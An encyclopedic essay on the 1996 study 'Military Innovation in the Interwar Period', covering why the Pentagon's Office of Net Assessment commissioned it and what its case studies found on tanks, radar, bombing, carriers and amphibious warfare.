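# Military Innovation in the Interwar Period: the 1996 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

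## Why the Pentagon commissioned a history of the 1920s and 1930s

*Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) is a volume of essays on how armed forces changed, or failed to change, between the two world wars. Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, military historians at Ohio State University, edited it for Cambridge University Press. Seven case studies cover tanks, amphibious landings, strategic bombing, close air support, aircraft carriers, submarines and radar, and three general essays follow. Military innovation here means a major change in how a force fights. Several states could obtain much the same machines between the wars but used them very differently, and the essays try to explain why. The Australian Army lists the book as mandatory reading for its lieutenant colonels.

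In *Two Lectures*, a pair of talks to American military audiences, Murray (2002) recalled that he and Millett had done the study in the early 1990s "at the behest of Andrew Marshall". Marshall directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from its creation in 1973 until he retired in January 2015. The office compares long-term military trends among rival states and sponsors outside studies. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), put its staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the office in March 2025, as Breaking Defense reported in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), and restored it that October on a smaller budget.

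For most of its first two decades, the Office of Net Assessment compared American forces with Soviet ones. Its interest in the 1920s came out of that work.

### Soviet theory and the 1992 assessment

Marshall told the story in his foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (published in 2002), an assessment that Andrew Krepinevich, then his military assistant, completed in July 1992. In the mid to late 1970s the office noticed that Soviet officers were writing as if a period of major change in warfare had begun. The United States was developing the technology, but the Soviet military was the one thinking hard about the consequences. Soviet writers called the change a "military-technical revolution" and put the "reconnaissance-strike complex" at its centre. This is a network that joins sensors, command posts and accurate long-range weapons, so that a force can find targets deep in enemy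 territory and hit them quickly without nuclear arms. Marshall's office first considered what this meant for competition with the Soviets, and concluded that since the prospect worried them, more American investment in such systems would worry them further.

Marshall kept thinking about the larger idea. In the mid-1980s he and Charles Wolf led a working group for a government commission on long-term strategy, with instructions to look twenty years ahead. The group singled out three developments for planners, one of which was major change in warfare.

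In December 1990, with the Cold War over and American troops gathering in the Persian Gulf, Marshall told Krepinevich that he wanted to go beyond the old balance-of-forces studies and ask how military competition itself might change. They met again on January 24, 1991, early in the air campaign against Iraq. They discussed whether they were seeing a fundamental change in how wars are fought, and how anyone would recognize a new "blitzkrieg" (the fast German armored offensive of the Second World War) on first seeing it. Marshall observed that such changes had usually surprised armed forces. The formal assessment began that August.

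Krepinevich defined a military-technical revolution by four elements: new technology, military systems that embody it, new ways of operating, and organizations adapted to both. Together they "alter fundamentally the character and conduct of military operations." The change could be slow. Krepinevich considered the shift from the trenches of the First World War to the mechanized campaigns of the Second revolutionary because of its size, even though it took a generation. He also argued that new equipment was not enough. When armed forces missed the potential gains, their leaders had often recognized the technology but failed to find the concepts and organization to go with it.

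Many readers nevertheless focused on the word "technical", and the office later changed the name to "revolution in military affairs". That phrase, also of Soviet origin, became the label for a long debate among American officers and analysts. In 1998 the Pentagon's professional journal, Joint Force Quarterly, filled much of a section of its anniversary issue with reprinted articles on the subject, including one by Murray. In his introduction to the issue, General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the same point as Krepinevich, that some armed forces had wasted good technology by keeping outdated forms of organization.

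Krepinevich thought the revolution had barely started, even after the Gulf War. American forces had needed almost six months to link their systems together, had realized only a fraction of what those systems could do, and had often failed to get useful information to the people who needed it. He compared the war to Cambrai, the 1917 battle in which the British first used tanks in mass, because both offered a glimpse of something that nobody yet knew how to exploit. "We may be in the early 1920s," he wrote. He offered this as an analogy, but it gave the office a reason to study the 1920s and 1930s.

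### The choice of precedent

Marshall gave two reasons for studying the interwar years. They illustrated the scale of change he expected, and they seemed close enough to the present to offer methods to copy, since he thought the American military's institutional arrangements were still reasonably similar. He hoped that studies of the "best performance" of American military organizations would yield strategies for innovation. He wanted to know how senior officials could identify the right innovations, perhaps through war games, exercises and experimental units, and how they could protect and promote the officers behind them. He also asked whether the Pentagon could learn to buy new equipment in small numbers for trials, and what part allies would play.

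Tight budgets made the parallel more attractive. Krepinevich pointed out that the American services had laid the foundations of carrier warfare, amphibious assault and strategic bombing during years of severe shortage. According to its summary, *Innovation*, the volume's eighth chapter (in Murray and Millett, 1996), argues that the Soviet collapse of 1991 was leading to a world of several powers, in which technology would keep changing fast while Western forces lost their Cold War funding. Those forces would have to innovate with less money and less idea of whom they would fight.

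Marshall's claim about institutions is somewhat overstated, because the interwar Army and Navy had no common civilian head below the president. Congress created the post of Secretary of Defense only in 1947, according to the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026). Krepinevich also noted an economic difference. Interwar aviation was a booming industry supported by public policy, and civilian aircraft and motor vehicles had much in common with military ones, so an air force with little money could draw on civilian industry. He left open whether the armed forces of the 1990s had anything comparable.

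In 2002 Murray himself raised a deeper doubt about comparing the interwar period with the present. The greatest difference, he said, was that the First World War had already shown most of the directions of change. Combined-arms tactics (tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft fighting as one team), submarine warfare, strategic bombing and even carrier warfare had all appeared in early form by November 1918. Interwar forces also had definite problems to solve. The US Navy could plan against Japan, and the German army against France and its eastern allies, though the US Army Air Corps developed its ideas with no particular enemy in view. The 1996 volume gives uncertainty about opponents as a reason for studying innovation, but most of the forces it studies did not face that uncertainty. According to Karl Lowe, who introduced the published lectures, Murray suggested that the years from 1872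 to 1914 might be more relevant. Industrial change in that period was enormous, and no recent great war had shown where it was heading.

The interwar cases are still useful, but for these reasons they are better evidence of how a military develops an idea than of how it chooses one.

### Seven comparisons and three essays

Each of the seven case studies compares three countries. Cambridge's online chapter pages list only the two editors, but a library catalogue entry for Murray and Millett (1996) lists the author of every chapter.

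| Subject | Author | Countries compared |
|---|---|---|
| Armored warfare | Williamson Murray | Britain, France, Germany |
| Amphibious warfare | Allan R. Millett | United States, Britain, Japan |
| Strategic bombing | Williamson Murray | Britain, United States, Germany |
| Close air support (air attack in direct aid of ground troops) | Richard R. Muller | Germany, Britain, United States |
| Aircraft carriers | Geoffrey Till | Britain, United States, Japan |
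| Submarines | Holger H. Herwig | Germany, Britain, United States |
| Radio and radar | Alan Beyerchen | Germany, Britain, United States |

Murray wrote the first of the general essays, *Innovation: Past and future*, and Millett wrote the second, *Patterns of military innovation in the interwar period*. Barry Watts, a defense analyst, and Murray wrote the last, *Military innovation in peacetime*, in Murray and Millett (1996). It asks the questions a Pentagon sponsor would want answered. Which technological, conceptual, operational and organizational factors produced fundamental change in peacetime? How long did it take to turn a vague vision into a capability that worked in combat? Did individuals matter more than groups, and does it make sense to separate people from the organizations around them?

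The publisher's descriptions differ on how many major military powers the book covers. The catalogue entry that names the chapter authors gives seven, while the WorldCat entry for *Military innovation in the interwar period* gives six. The chapter titles name five. Britain appears in all seven comparisons, the United States in six, Germany in five, Japan in two and France in one. No title mentions the Soviet Union or Italy. The Soviet omission is curious because the project started from Soviet military thought.

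### What the comparisons can establish

The WorldCat description also states the study's premise. In 1914 the opposing armies and navies were alike down to the strength of their companies and the design of their battleships, but by 1939 they had grown apart after answering the same problems in different ways. If three countries could all build the same machine and only one learned to fight with it, the machine cannot explain the difference. The historian has to look at what differed between the countries, which might be doctrine (a force's official account of how it intends to fight), organization, strategy, money or leadership.

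Comparing cases where the available inventions were similar can refute the belief that inventions transform war by themselves, but it can't show how much inventions matter. This limit is important because Marshall's office had already concluded from military history that large changes in warfare require new concepts and new organizations. The cases could illustrate that conclusion and add a great deal of detail, but they were poorly suited to overturning it.

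A harder problem is that the countries differed in many ways at once. In his short account of British carriers, Krepinevich blamed their slow development on the Royal Air Force, which controlled the aircraft that flew from Royal Navy ships. But he added that geography also mattered, since the British regarded their island as a huge aircraft carrier off the Continent and felt less need than the Americans or Japanese to carry air power across an ocean. Both explanations fit, and there was no country with Britain's organization and America's geography to help separate them. Historians can still follow the arguments inside each navy through its records and judge which considerations moved the people who made the decisions. Claims about cause in a book of this kind rest more on that work than on comparing countries.

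The seven chapters each compare three countries, but the twenty-one cases come from only five countries, so they are not independent tests. All seven British cases occurred under the same governments, with the same budgets and the same reluctance to send an army to the Continent. A pattern that recurs across chapters may therefore have a single cause.

The contributors also knew how the war had turned out. Murray acknowledged this problem in 2002, warning that historians who work backward from the German breakthrough on the Meuse in May 1940, or from the Battle of Midway, can easily pick out the decisions that led there but tend to leave out the uncertainties, arguments and accidents. Officers in the 1920s did not know which side of a doctrinal debate would prove right, and they could have chosen differently. Murray still thought the past worth consulting because it was the only guide available.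 His warning also applies to the study's choice of subjects. All seven were important in the Second World War, whereas an officer in 1925 faced a longer list of promising ideas and had to spend money without knowing which would fail. The volume does at least cover failures as well as the best performances that Marshall had in mind. Herwig's chapter on submarines is titled *Innovation ignored*, and several others compare a failure with a success.

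Even the use of the word "innovation" depends partly on hindsight. In ordinary English, any new practice is an innovation, good or bad. Scholars of military innovation generally reserve the term for changes that make a force more effective, though they admit that this is methodologically awkward. It is most awkward in peacetime, when there is no fighting to show whether a change was an improvement. Suppose two armies reorganize in 1930 with equal energy and care, and one of them loses badly in 1940. By the scholars' usual definition, only the winner innovated. Anyone who then looks for what innovators have in common will study only the winners and miss whatever the losers did in the same way.

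## What the study found on land and in the air: tanks, bombers and radar

Williamson Murray's chapter on armored warfare in the 1996 volume compares Britain, France and Germany. Germany started in the worst position, because the Treaty of Versailles barred it from having tanks and limited its army to 100,000 men, yet its tank divisions led the defeat of France in 1940. The following account of the German and French armies comes from Murray's later work on the subject, the article *Comparative Approaches to Interwar Innovation* (Joint Force Quarterly, 2000) and his 2002 lectures.

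### Germany: doctrine before tanks

The Treaty of Versailles forced the German army to cut about 80 percent of its officers. General Hans von Seeckt, who took command in the early 1920s, used the reduction to put the general staff in charge, ahead of other groups such as decorated combat veterans. The general staff was a corps of planners who took military history seriously and whom the army chose partly for their intellect. Murray argued in 2002 that their habits of study came to dominate the army.

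Seeckt set up 57 committees to study the First World War while experienced officers still remembered it clearly. He asked them what situations had arisen that nobody had considered before the war, how well prewar ideas had dealt with them, what guidelines had come out of the use of new weapons, and which new problems still had no solution. The army combined the answers in two doctrinal studies in 1923 and 1924, which Murray considered the most reliable tactical doctrine in Europe. But the Germans never examined their strategic mistakes with the same honesty, and Murray thought they repeated nearly all of them in the next war.

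Seeckt began to experiment before the committees had finished their work. In 1922 the army tried out motorized troops in the Harz Mountains. He approved of the exercise but wrote that much about the tactical use of motor vehicles was still unclear, so he sent the report to every staff for use in lectures and told troop commanders to run their own practical exercises. He was interested in motorized troops because mobility could help make up for an army's weakness.

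In 1932 three senior generals rewrote the earlier studies as a manual, *Die Truppenführung* (roughly, "the command of troops"). Two of them, Werner von Fritsch and Ludwig Beck, soon became the army's commander and its chief of staff. The three generals expected battle to be confusing and wanted junior officers to use their own judgment. They also warned that tanks lose the benefit of their speed when commanders tie them closely to infantry. German units had no tanks at the time, so they used cars covered in plywood on maneuvers.

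The Germans learned partly by watching the British, who held trials with mechanized forces until 1934. In a report that Murray dates to 1926, German observers concluded that tanks could greatly help an army exploit a breakthrough, and recommended experiments in stopping tanks that had reached the rear. After the 1934 trials, the chief of the German general staff circulated another long report.

Hitler authorized a massive expansion of the army in 1933. In 1935 a battalion-sized tank force impressed Fritsch and Beck enough that they approved three panzer (armored) divisions. That summer, before the first of these existed, Beck was already studying on paper how to use whole armored corps. The new divisions had their own motorized infantry, artillery, engineers and signal troops, so they extended a doctrine that officers from every branch already knew. Erwin Rommel, an infantryman until the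 end of 1939, took over a panzer division and within months led it with great success in France.

Even so, few senior German officers believed in deep armored advances until the Polish campaign of September 1939. After one exercise, General Gerd von Rundstedt told Heinz Guderian, the best-known German tank advocate, that it was "all nonsense". Even in 1940, panzer divisions made up less than a tenth of the army. Ordinary infantry divisions held French attention in northern Belgium while rifle regiments, supported by artillery, forced the crossing of the Meuse that the tanks then exploited.

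This success took more than honest study of the last war. Murray knew of only two major inquiries into the lessons of 1914 to 1918, the German one and an American one carried out by General John Pershing's headquarters in 1919. The American inquiry gave the US Army sound field regulations. That army was about the size of Germany's, but it gave talented officers no preference in promotion, scattered its troops in tiny garrisons across a continent, and had almost no money for large exercises. It learned combined-arms tactics in combat, with heavy losses. The Germans, by contrast, could assemble their troops and try out what the committees had taught them.

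### France: scripted maneuvers

The French army lost more than a million and a quarter men in the First World War, many of them in failed offensives. It drew its lessons mainly from one late success, in the summer and fall of 1918, when General Eugène Debeney's First Army made short, tightly controlled advances behind heavy artillery fire, with light losses. Debeney later directed the war college, which helps explain why the army chose this example. Murray judges that these battles were not typical even of 1918.

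French maneuvers tested little, because officers followed detailed scripts. General Maurice Gamelin called a 1930 exercise in Lorraine "not an attack but a funeral procession", with the infantry trailing behind the tanks. Yet when Gamelin commanded the army later in the decade, he tightened control. Serving officers needed the high command's approval for every article, book and lecture, and units could not hold maneuvers with medium tanks unless a member of the high command was present. Proposals for an armored division came up repeatedly at meetings, and Gamelin kept asking for more study. The French formed their first armored division on December 16, 1939, two and a half months after Poland's defeat.

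France also had trouble producing tanks, but Murray thought Germany's production problems were just as bad, so he blamed a lack of French will. A lack of will is harder to establish than the dates. By the late 1930s the French expected to defend their own soil and the Germans expected to attack, so the French had better reasons to prefer firepower to speed. This difference in strategy may explain part of the contrast that Murray attributed to closed minds.

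### Britain: too little innovation, or the wrong kind?

Britain held the first large mechanized trials but still fought poorly with tanks. The usual explanation is that its army changed too little. The National Interest's *No End of a Lesson* attributes a long decline of British armored forces to tight budgets and the cost of garrisoning an empire. Murray added in 2002 that the army had treated its tank advocates badly. The German army protected the abrasive Guderian and promoted him quickly. J. F. C. Fuller, the leading British theorist, fell out with his army, partly because it disliked intellectual officers and partly because he had a sharp temper.

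Kuo, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argued almost the opposite in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021). He argued that the British army innovated boldly and that doing so caused harm. He lists Murray's 1996 chapter among the accounts he says need correcting.

His theory starts with an army whose commitments grow while its resources shrink. Its desperate leaders listen to radical proposals, interpret weak evidence hopefully and give objections too little thought. They fund the new force by cutting back the old ones. In war the new force disappoints, and the army has lost the older skills it would need instead. Britain after 1918 fits the first part well. The empire had reached its greatest extent, yet within two years of the armistice the army had shrunk from 3.5 million men to 350,000. In 1919 the cabinet told the services to assume there would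 be no great war for ten years, and for much of the 1920s the army bore almost all the real cuts in defense spending.

Fuller and the military writer Basil Liddell Hart offered a way out. Fast formations made up almost entirely of tanks would win great wars and small ones, with fewer men and less money. The trials gave them little support:

- In 1927 an infantry division marched overnight and beat the Experimental Mechanized Force to the high ground that both wanted.
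- In 1928 the same division, with some tanks, armored cars, cavalry and guns added, fought the armored force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate.
- In 1934 Colonel George Lindsay led a mixed force of tanks, infantry and artillery on a raid behind the lines of an unmechanized division, which blocked his retreat with mines and anti-tank guns.

Tank advocates explained these results away. Liddell Hart complained that umpires overrated anti-tank guns, and the Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's leadership for the 1934 defeat. The army then favored the ideas of Colonel Percy Hobart, who wanted an independent tank brigade with very little infantry or artillery. Its last prewar design for an armored division had only one infantry battalion, though four later became standard.

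Kuo looked for the consequences in the desert war against Rommel between February 1941 and November 1942. The British usually had more tanks, guns and infantry, but Rommel placed anti-tank guns well forward and drew British tanks onto them. The British attacked without the artillery and infantry that could have silenced those guns. British gunners had no standard method for supporting fast tanks, and infantry units did not know how to work with them. British results improved in the second half of 1942, as the Eighth Army went back to the methods of 1918. It won the Second Battle of El Alamein that autumn with infantry advancing behind artillery barrages and heavy tanks in support.

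Murray and Kuo agree about Germany more than Kuo's criticism implies. Murray wrote in Joint Force Quarterly that the Germans never set out to create "Blitzkrieg", and both men credit them with adding tanks to methods that dated from 1918. They disagree about how the British went wrong, and the makeup of the British armored division is strong evidence for Kuo. The British designed the division around the tank and left out most of the infantry, which an army that had merely neglected the tank would not have done.

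Kuo's explanation of the mistake is less convincing. Twelve years passed between the first trial and the outbreak of war, so the process was not rushed. One case also cannot show that squeezed armies innovate badly in general, and Kuo acknowledges that his German comparison is not a direct test of the theory. The recovery at Alamein coincided with better-equipped infantry, a new commander and two months of training. Some British choices also turned out well. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of *Victory to Defeat*, a history of the British Army from 1918 to 1940, names the organization of the 7th Armored Division in Egypt as a successful interwar decision.

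Some of the disagreement comes from the word "innovation". Kuo uses it to mean the creation of a new capability, good or bad. Britain innovated by that definition, but not by the more common one, which requires an improvement. The definition matters because a reader who decides that Britain failed to innovate will conclude that its army needed bolder reformers, whereas Kuo's evidence suggests that the army needed to take its own trials more seriously.

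### Radar and the system around it

Beyerchen (1996), in *From radio to radar*, his chapter of the volume, began with a device that Christian Hülsmeyer, a young German, showed to shipping companies in 1904. It sent out radio waves and picked up their reflections from objects up to about five kilometers away. Nobody bought it, as the companies had little money to invest and already had wireless telegraphy. Beyerchen observed that budgets are nearly always tight and that some existing device nearly always meets the need at least partly. He therefore argued that the timing of a successful innovation depends on "whether laymen can envision its possibilities."

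Radar detects aircraft in much the same way. A transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves, the aircraft reflects a little of it, and a receiver picks up the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance:

distance = (speed of light × delay) ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the pulse's trip out and back. An echo from an aircraft 120 miles away returns in about 1.3 thousandths of a second.

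In January 1935 British officials asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government scientist, whether a radio "death ray" was feasible. He thought it unlikely but said that radio could detect aircraft, and in February his team used a BBC transmitter to show that a bomber reflected radio waves. According to Lynch (2019), in *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System*, the government approved a coastal network called Chain Home in September 1935, while research was still going on, and had 20 stations running along the east coast by September 1939. The network cost about £10 million and gave roughly 20 minutes' warning. It could not detect aircraft below about 1,000 feet, and its operators had to make difficult calculations to locate a target. The British built it despite these limits, then added shorter towers to catch low-flying aircraft and a display that showed positions on a map.

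A warning was useful only if it reached fighter pilots in time. Staff in control rooms combined the radar reports with those of the Observer Corps, whose members watched for aircraft from the ground. According to Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day*, women pushed colored markers across a large map as a raid's position, height and target became clearer. Regional controllers received the same information and sent up fighters to intercept. The British had already run an air-defense system in 1918 that lacked only radar, and Murray credited it with stopping that year's German bombing campaign.

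The project also had the right people in the right jobs. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding funded the first radar experiments as head of the Royal Air Force's research, then took over Fighter Command and had to make the equipment work in battle. Lynch, drawing on Beyerchen's chapter, identifies three roles: Dowding was the military champion, Watson-Watt was the entrepreneur who found money and dealt with industry, and Sir Henry Tizard was the technical expert. Tizard's committee worked out how to pass on warnings and guide fighters to their targets.

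German engineers were at least as advanced as the British. *Freya*, an early German radar, was smaller than Chain Home, gave a sharper picture and was easier to turn and move (Engineering News, 2016). *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* (1997) ranks some German designs of 1939 among the best in the world and calls Chain Home a technical dead end that the British joined skillfully to a new command system. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, did not understand how much the British depended on that system. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, he stopped attacking radar and control stations in the summer of 1940 because he thought the raids were ineffective.

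American radar research began by accident in June 1930. Lawrence Hyland of the Naval Research Laboratory was measuring a radio beam near an airfield when passing aircraft reflected it and made the signal waver. Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* describes the early research as the part-time pursuit of a handful of scientists.

Britain's command system and its need for air defense explain a good deal of why it gained so much from radar in 1940. The discovery that radio could detect aircraft does not explain it, since scientists in Germany and the United States made the same discovery. Britain was an island within reach of German bombers, while the Germans were preparing to attack and the Americans had an ocean on either side. Comparing the three countries cannot show how much of Britain's success came from organizational skill and how much from fear of attack.

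### Bombing without realistic tests

Dowding built his defenses inside an air force whose leaders cared more about bombers. Hugh Trenchard, its founding figure, believed that bombing a country's industry would decisively affect civilian morale (Meilinger, 1997, *The Paths of Heaven*). Neville Chamberlain's government prioritized buying fighters, largely against the air force's advice.

Trenchard's theory assumed that crews could find their targets, which the Royal Air Force had good reason to doubt. Its bombing trials took place in daylight and good weather, often at heights that would have been suicidal over a defended target, and crews did not have to identify the target themselves. When someone asked Arthur Tedder, a future air marshal, in the early 1930s how crews would find targets at night or in bad weather, he replied, "You tell me!" In May 1938 the assistant chief of the air staff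 admitted that accuracy in the previous year's home-defense exercise had been very poor. A year later the commander of one bomber group said that crews navigating by dead reckoning (working out their position from speed, heading and time) could at best get within fifty miles of a target.

Little changed until 1941, when the Butt Report analyzed actual raids after nearly two years of war. According to Murray's summary in Joint Force Quarterly, it showed that barely a third of crews were getting within five miles of their targets. A circle with that radius covers almost 80 square miles, which is larger than most cities.

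The air staff was just as confident that escort fighters would not work. When Dowding advised in March 1940 that bombers would need long-range fighters to protect them over Germany, the Air Ministry replied that a long-range fighter must always perform worse than a short-range one, and called the escort fighter a myth. Winston Churchill got a similar answer a year later and remarked that it "closed many doors."

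American airmen made a related mistake. Most of them dismissed the last war as irrelevant, trusted technology to solve any tactical problem, and found it hard to picture a specific enemy across such distances, so they planned against a generic one. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School taught that high-altitude bombers could cripple an enemy by hitting selected points in its "industrial web", the network of industries on which its economy depended. Their imagined enemy had no serious air defenses and did not adapt. They modeled its economy on their own country's, but Germany's had different strengths and weaknesses. By Murray's account, American commanders understood what kind of war they were fighting only after two disastrous raids on the German town of Schweinfurt.

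Murray put the British bomber force in the same category, but it fits less well there. By May 1939 no British officer could have had much doubt about the likely enemy, but knowing the enemy did not help the air force while it left its main assumptions untested, and it still did not act on the fifty-mile figure.

### Close air support

Richard Muller's chapter on close air support covers the years from 1918 to 1941. In his later account, Murray traces the strengths and weaknesses of the German, British and American air forces to their views on bombing. British and American airmen had focused so heavily on strategic bombing that in the first years of the Second World War they could not properly support troops, scout for them or cut enemy supply lines. The Germans had studied how aircraft were used in the First World War and prepared for all of these tasks. They had not neglected strategic bombing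 either, and in 1940 they had the world's best equipment for bombing targets they could not see.

Geography influenced these choices too. Meilinger pointed out that Britain and the United States were sea powers, used to long-range economic warfare by blockade, while the continental countries naturally thought of aircraft as support for their armies. But the British had already learned to work with ground troops by 1918. According to StrategyPage, they did not regain that standard of air-ground cooperation until 1942 or 1943, about when the Eighth Army was relearning how to use tanks, infantry and artillery together.

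## What the study found at sea: carriers, amphibious landings and submarines

The US Navy tested its ideas about aircraft much more honestly than the British and American bomber forces tested theirs. Its carriers are the standard example of successful peacetime innovation, and recent writers on military AI still use them as a model. Geoffrey Till was more cautious in "Adopting the aircraft carrier", his chapter in the 1996 volume. He argued that the British, American and Japanese navies all underestimated how much aircraft would change war at sea. He thought the Japanese understood this best and the British least, but that the differences were "matters of degree".

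### War games at Newport

According to the National Academies' *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004), all the technology for a carrier existed by the end of the First World War. Aircraft could drop bombs and carry simple radios, and the British had experimented with cables to stop them on landing. But nobody knew how to use large numbers of ship-based aircraft in battle.

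The Americans began to work this out in war games, which Murray described in his 2002 lectures. Admiral William Sims, who had led American naval forces in European waters during the war, afterward became president of the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Student officers there commanded miniature fleets against each other. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) recounts that Sims wanted the rules to match real data, so the faculty wrote regularly to aviators and, from 1921, to the Navy's new Bureau of Aeronautics. Captain Harris Laning, who ran the tactics department, let players use aircraft almost as they liked, as long as the planes did only what aviators thought possible.

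In a game at the end of 1923, the Blue (American) fleet had five carriers and the Red fleet had four. Blue launched 200 aircraft, which damaged Red's carriers and one of its battleships. The real US Navy had only one carrier at the time, the converted coal ship *Langley*, and was not yet using it with the fleet.

The players learned that carriers and battleships deliver their firepower differently. Two lines of battleships fire at each other more or less continuously, in a stream. Each side loses ships gradually, and the survivors shift their fire to whichever enemy ships remain. A carrier's aircraft arrive together, in a pulse, and then have to fly back, refuel and rearm before they can attack again. The expected damage from one pulse is simple to calculate:

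expected hits = aircraft launched × chance that each aircraft scores a hit

Suppose each aircraft has a 10 percent chance of scoring a hit. A strike by 20 aircraft will score two hits on average before the enemy can reply, and a strike by 60 will score six. This assumes that the chance of a hit stays the same as the strike grows. In practice, a large strike might overwhelm the defenders' guns, or its aircraft might get in each other's way.

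Striking first matters more with pulses of aircraft than with streams of gunfire, because a carrier with a wrecked flight deck cannot launch a counterattack. Players in the war games therefore concluded that enemy carriers should be the first target, and that each carrier should launch as many aircraft as possible at once.

### From the game floor to the fleet

Joseph Reeves had attended the college in 1923 and then run its tactics department. In 1925 he took command of *Langley* and set out to operate more aircraft from it. His crew improved the use of arresting cables and invented crash barriers to stop any plane that missed them. They also began parking aircraft on deck instead of taking each one below before the next could land. Within a year, by Murray's account, the number of aircraft *Langley* could operate in simulated combat rose from 14 to 48. At the illustrative hit rate of 10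 percent, that would raise expected hits from 1.4 to 4.8 without a new ship or weapon.

Reeves owed his command to Admiral William Moffett, who headed the Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933. Moffett stayed long enough to win the trust of Congress and senior officers, and to protect people like Reeves from interference. His bureau had its own money for engines, arresting gear and other small improvements. A law that van Tol dates to 1925 required the commanders of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations to be aviators, so officers could specialize in flying and still hope to command a ship.

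The Navy tested its ideas at sea in the Fleet Problems, a series of large exercises between 1923 and 1940. It had no carrier available for the first exercise, so two battleships played the part of carriers, and umpires ruled that a single plane with miniature bombs had destroyed a spillway of the Panama Canal, according to McCue (2005), in *Wotan's Workshop*. Instructors from Newport often served as umpires and used the results in the college's next games.

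Two large, fast carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, joined the exercises in 1929 for Fleet Problem IX. *Saratoga* left the attacking fleet with one light cruiser, sped toward the Panama Canal and launched 70 aircraft from about 145 miles away. The aircraft surprised the defenders and attacked two sets of locks and two airfields. *Saratoga* was originally meant to have a battleship escort, but seems to have gone ahead without it because the escort's destroyers were short of fuel.

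Accounts of the raid often leave out what happened to the carriers. *Lexington* ran into enemy battleships, and the umpires ruled it damaged instead of sunk only to keep the exercise going. They ruled that *Saratoga* had been sunk three times, by battleships, a submarine and finally *Lexington*'s aircraft. In 1933 *Lexington* ran into battleships again. An admiral who read these reports carefully could reasonably doubt that carriers should fight on their own.

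### Britain and Japan

Britain led the world in carriers in 1918, but that year the new Royal Air Force took over the Royal Navy's aircraft and most of its experienced aviators. According to van Tol, this removed the people who might have done for the Royal Navy what Moffett and Reeves did for the U.S. Navy. Anyone who wanted to fly now joined a service that rewarded belief in strategic bombing, while ambitious naval officers had better routes to the top than aviation. The Royal Air Force also opposed larger air groups for carriers, because it would have had to supply the extra aircraft from a fixed budget.

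The Royal Navy's early lead also became a handicap. It had four carriers designed before anyone really understood carrier operations, and it could not afford to replace them. Their limits shaped the aircraft, which in turn shaped the tactics. British officers already had a clear idea that naval aircraft should find the enemy fleet and direct their own fleet's guns. Van Tol thought this idea was so clear that it left little room for questioning.

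Britain's strategic position makes it harder to put all the blame on the Royal Air Force. By the late 1930s British naval planners expected to face Germany, Italy and Japan, while the Americans could plan mainly for one ocean and one enemy, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981) explains. The Royal Navy was not generally hostile to invention either. After the Second World War it was the first to develop the steam catapult, the angled flight deck and the optical landing aid, and the Americans copied all three. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011), written at Marshall's request, traces that later history. By the time of these inventions the Royal Navy had its aircraft back, which fits van Tol's explanation, but it also had years of combat experience and the new problem of landing jets on ships.

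Japan's economy was about a seventh the size of America's, yet for most of the interwar period Japan put roughly as much into defense. O'Neil (2003), in *Military Transformation as a Competitive Systemic Process*, another study that Marshall sponsored, attributes this to cheap Japanese manpower and low American spending. Naval treaties held Japan to the world's third-largest fleet, so its officers tried to make up for having fewer ships with better equipment and tactics. Japan entered the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots than the Americans, which supports Till's ranking. But it trained new pilots slowly and could not replace its losses at Midway and afterward.

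### How much the Americans knew before the war

Later research has mostly confirmed Till's caution about the Americans. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, found that official reports on the Fleet Problems focused on operational shortcomings and were still based on the assumption that battleships would decide a war. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King was still warning against using carriers for sustained strikes in his guidance. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic* rejects the popular story that "battleship" admirals ignored aircraft and submarines. Both accounts can be true, because the admirals could take aircraft seriously and still see them as support for the battle fleet.

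The Navy learned to use several carriers together only after heavy losses. In the battles around Guadalcanal in late 1942, carriers operated alone or in loose pairs. Their fighter control was unreliable and their launch schedules conflicted. The Japanese sank *Wasp* and *Hornet*. Commanders then wrote their own proposals for grouping carriers and coordinating their launches, and the Pacific Fleet issued common doctrine in mid-1943. By early 1944 the fast carriers had moved beyond single pulses, the great insight of the 1923 game, and were sending a "continuous flow" of aircraft over their targets.

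Van Tol found no record that anyone at Newport used games in the 1930s to study how several carriers should work together, even though Reeves commanded the whole US Fleet in the middle of the decade. This gap may help explain the trouble in 1942. Treaties limited the number of real carriers, but players in 1923 had given themselves five when real ones were also scarce. In the 1920s, bombs and aircraft were too weak for carriers to replace battleships, so even officers who foresaw the change would have had to wait for better weapons.

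### Amphibious landings

The war plan against Japan also gave the US Marine Corps its main task, which was to capture islands on the fleet's route to the Philippines. American planners doubted that the Army could hold the Philippines until the fleet arrived. According to O'Neil, a secure defense of the main island would probably have taken at least 75,000 troops, more than five times as many as were there. Japan held most of the islands between Hawaii and the Philippines. In a 1923 thesis at Newport, Chester Nimitz, who later commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that the American fleet would have to refuel at sea or seize bases on the way.

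McCue also repeats the view of Hector Bywater's biographer that American planners took the idea of advancing from island to island from Bywater's 1925 book, *The Great Pacific War*. Bywater was a British journalist who worked out naval campaigns with clockwork model ships on a pond. Fifteen months after the book came out, the planners dropped a direct dash to the Philippines in favor of an island-by-island advance. Bywater may have helped to spread the idea, but Nimitz's thesis came two years before the book.

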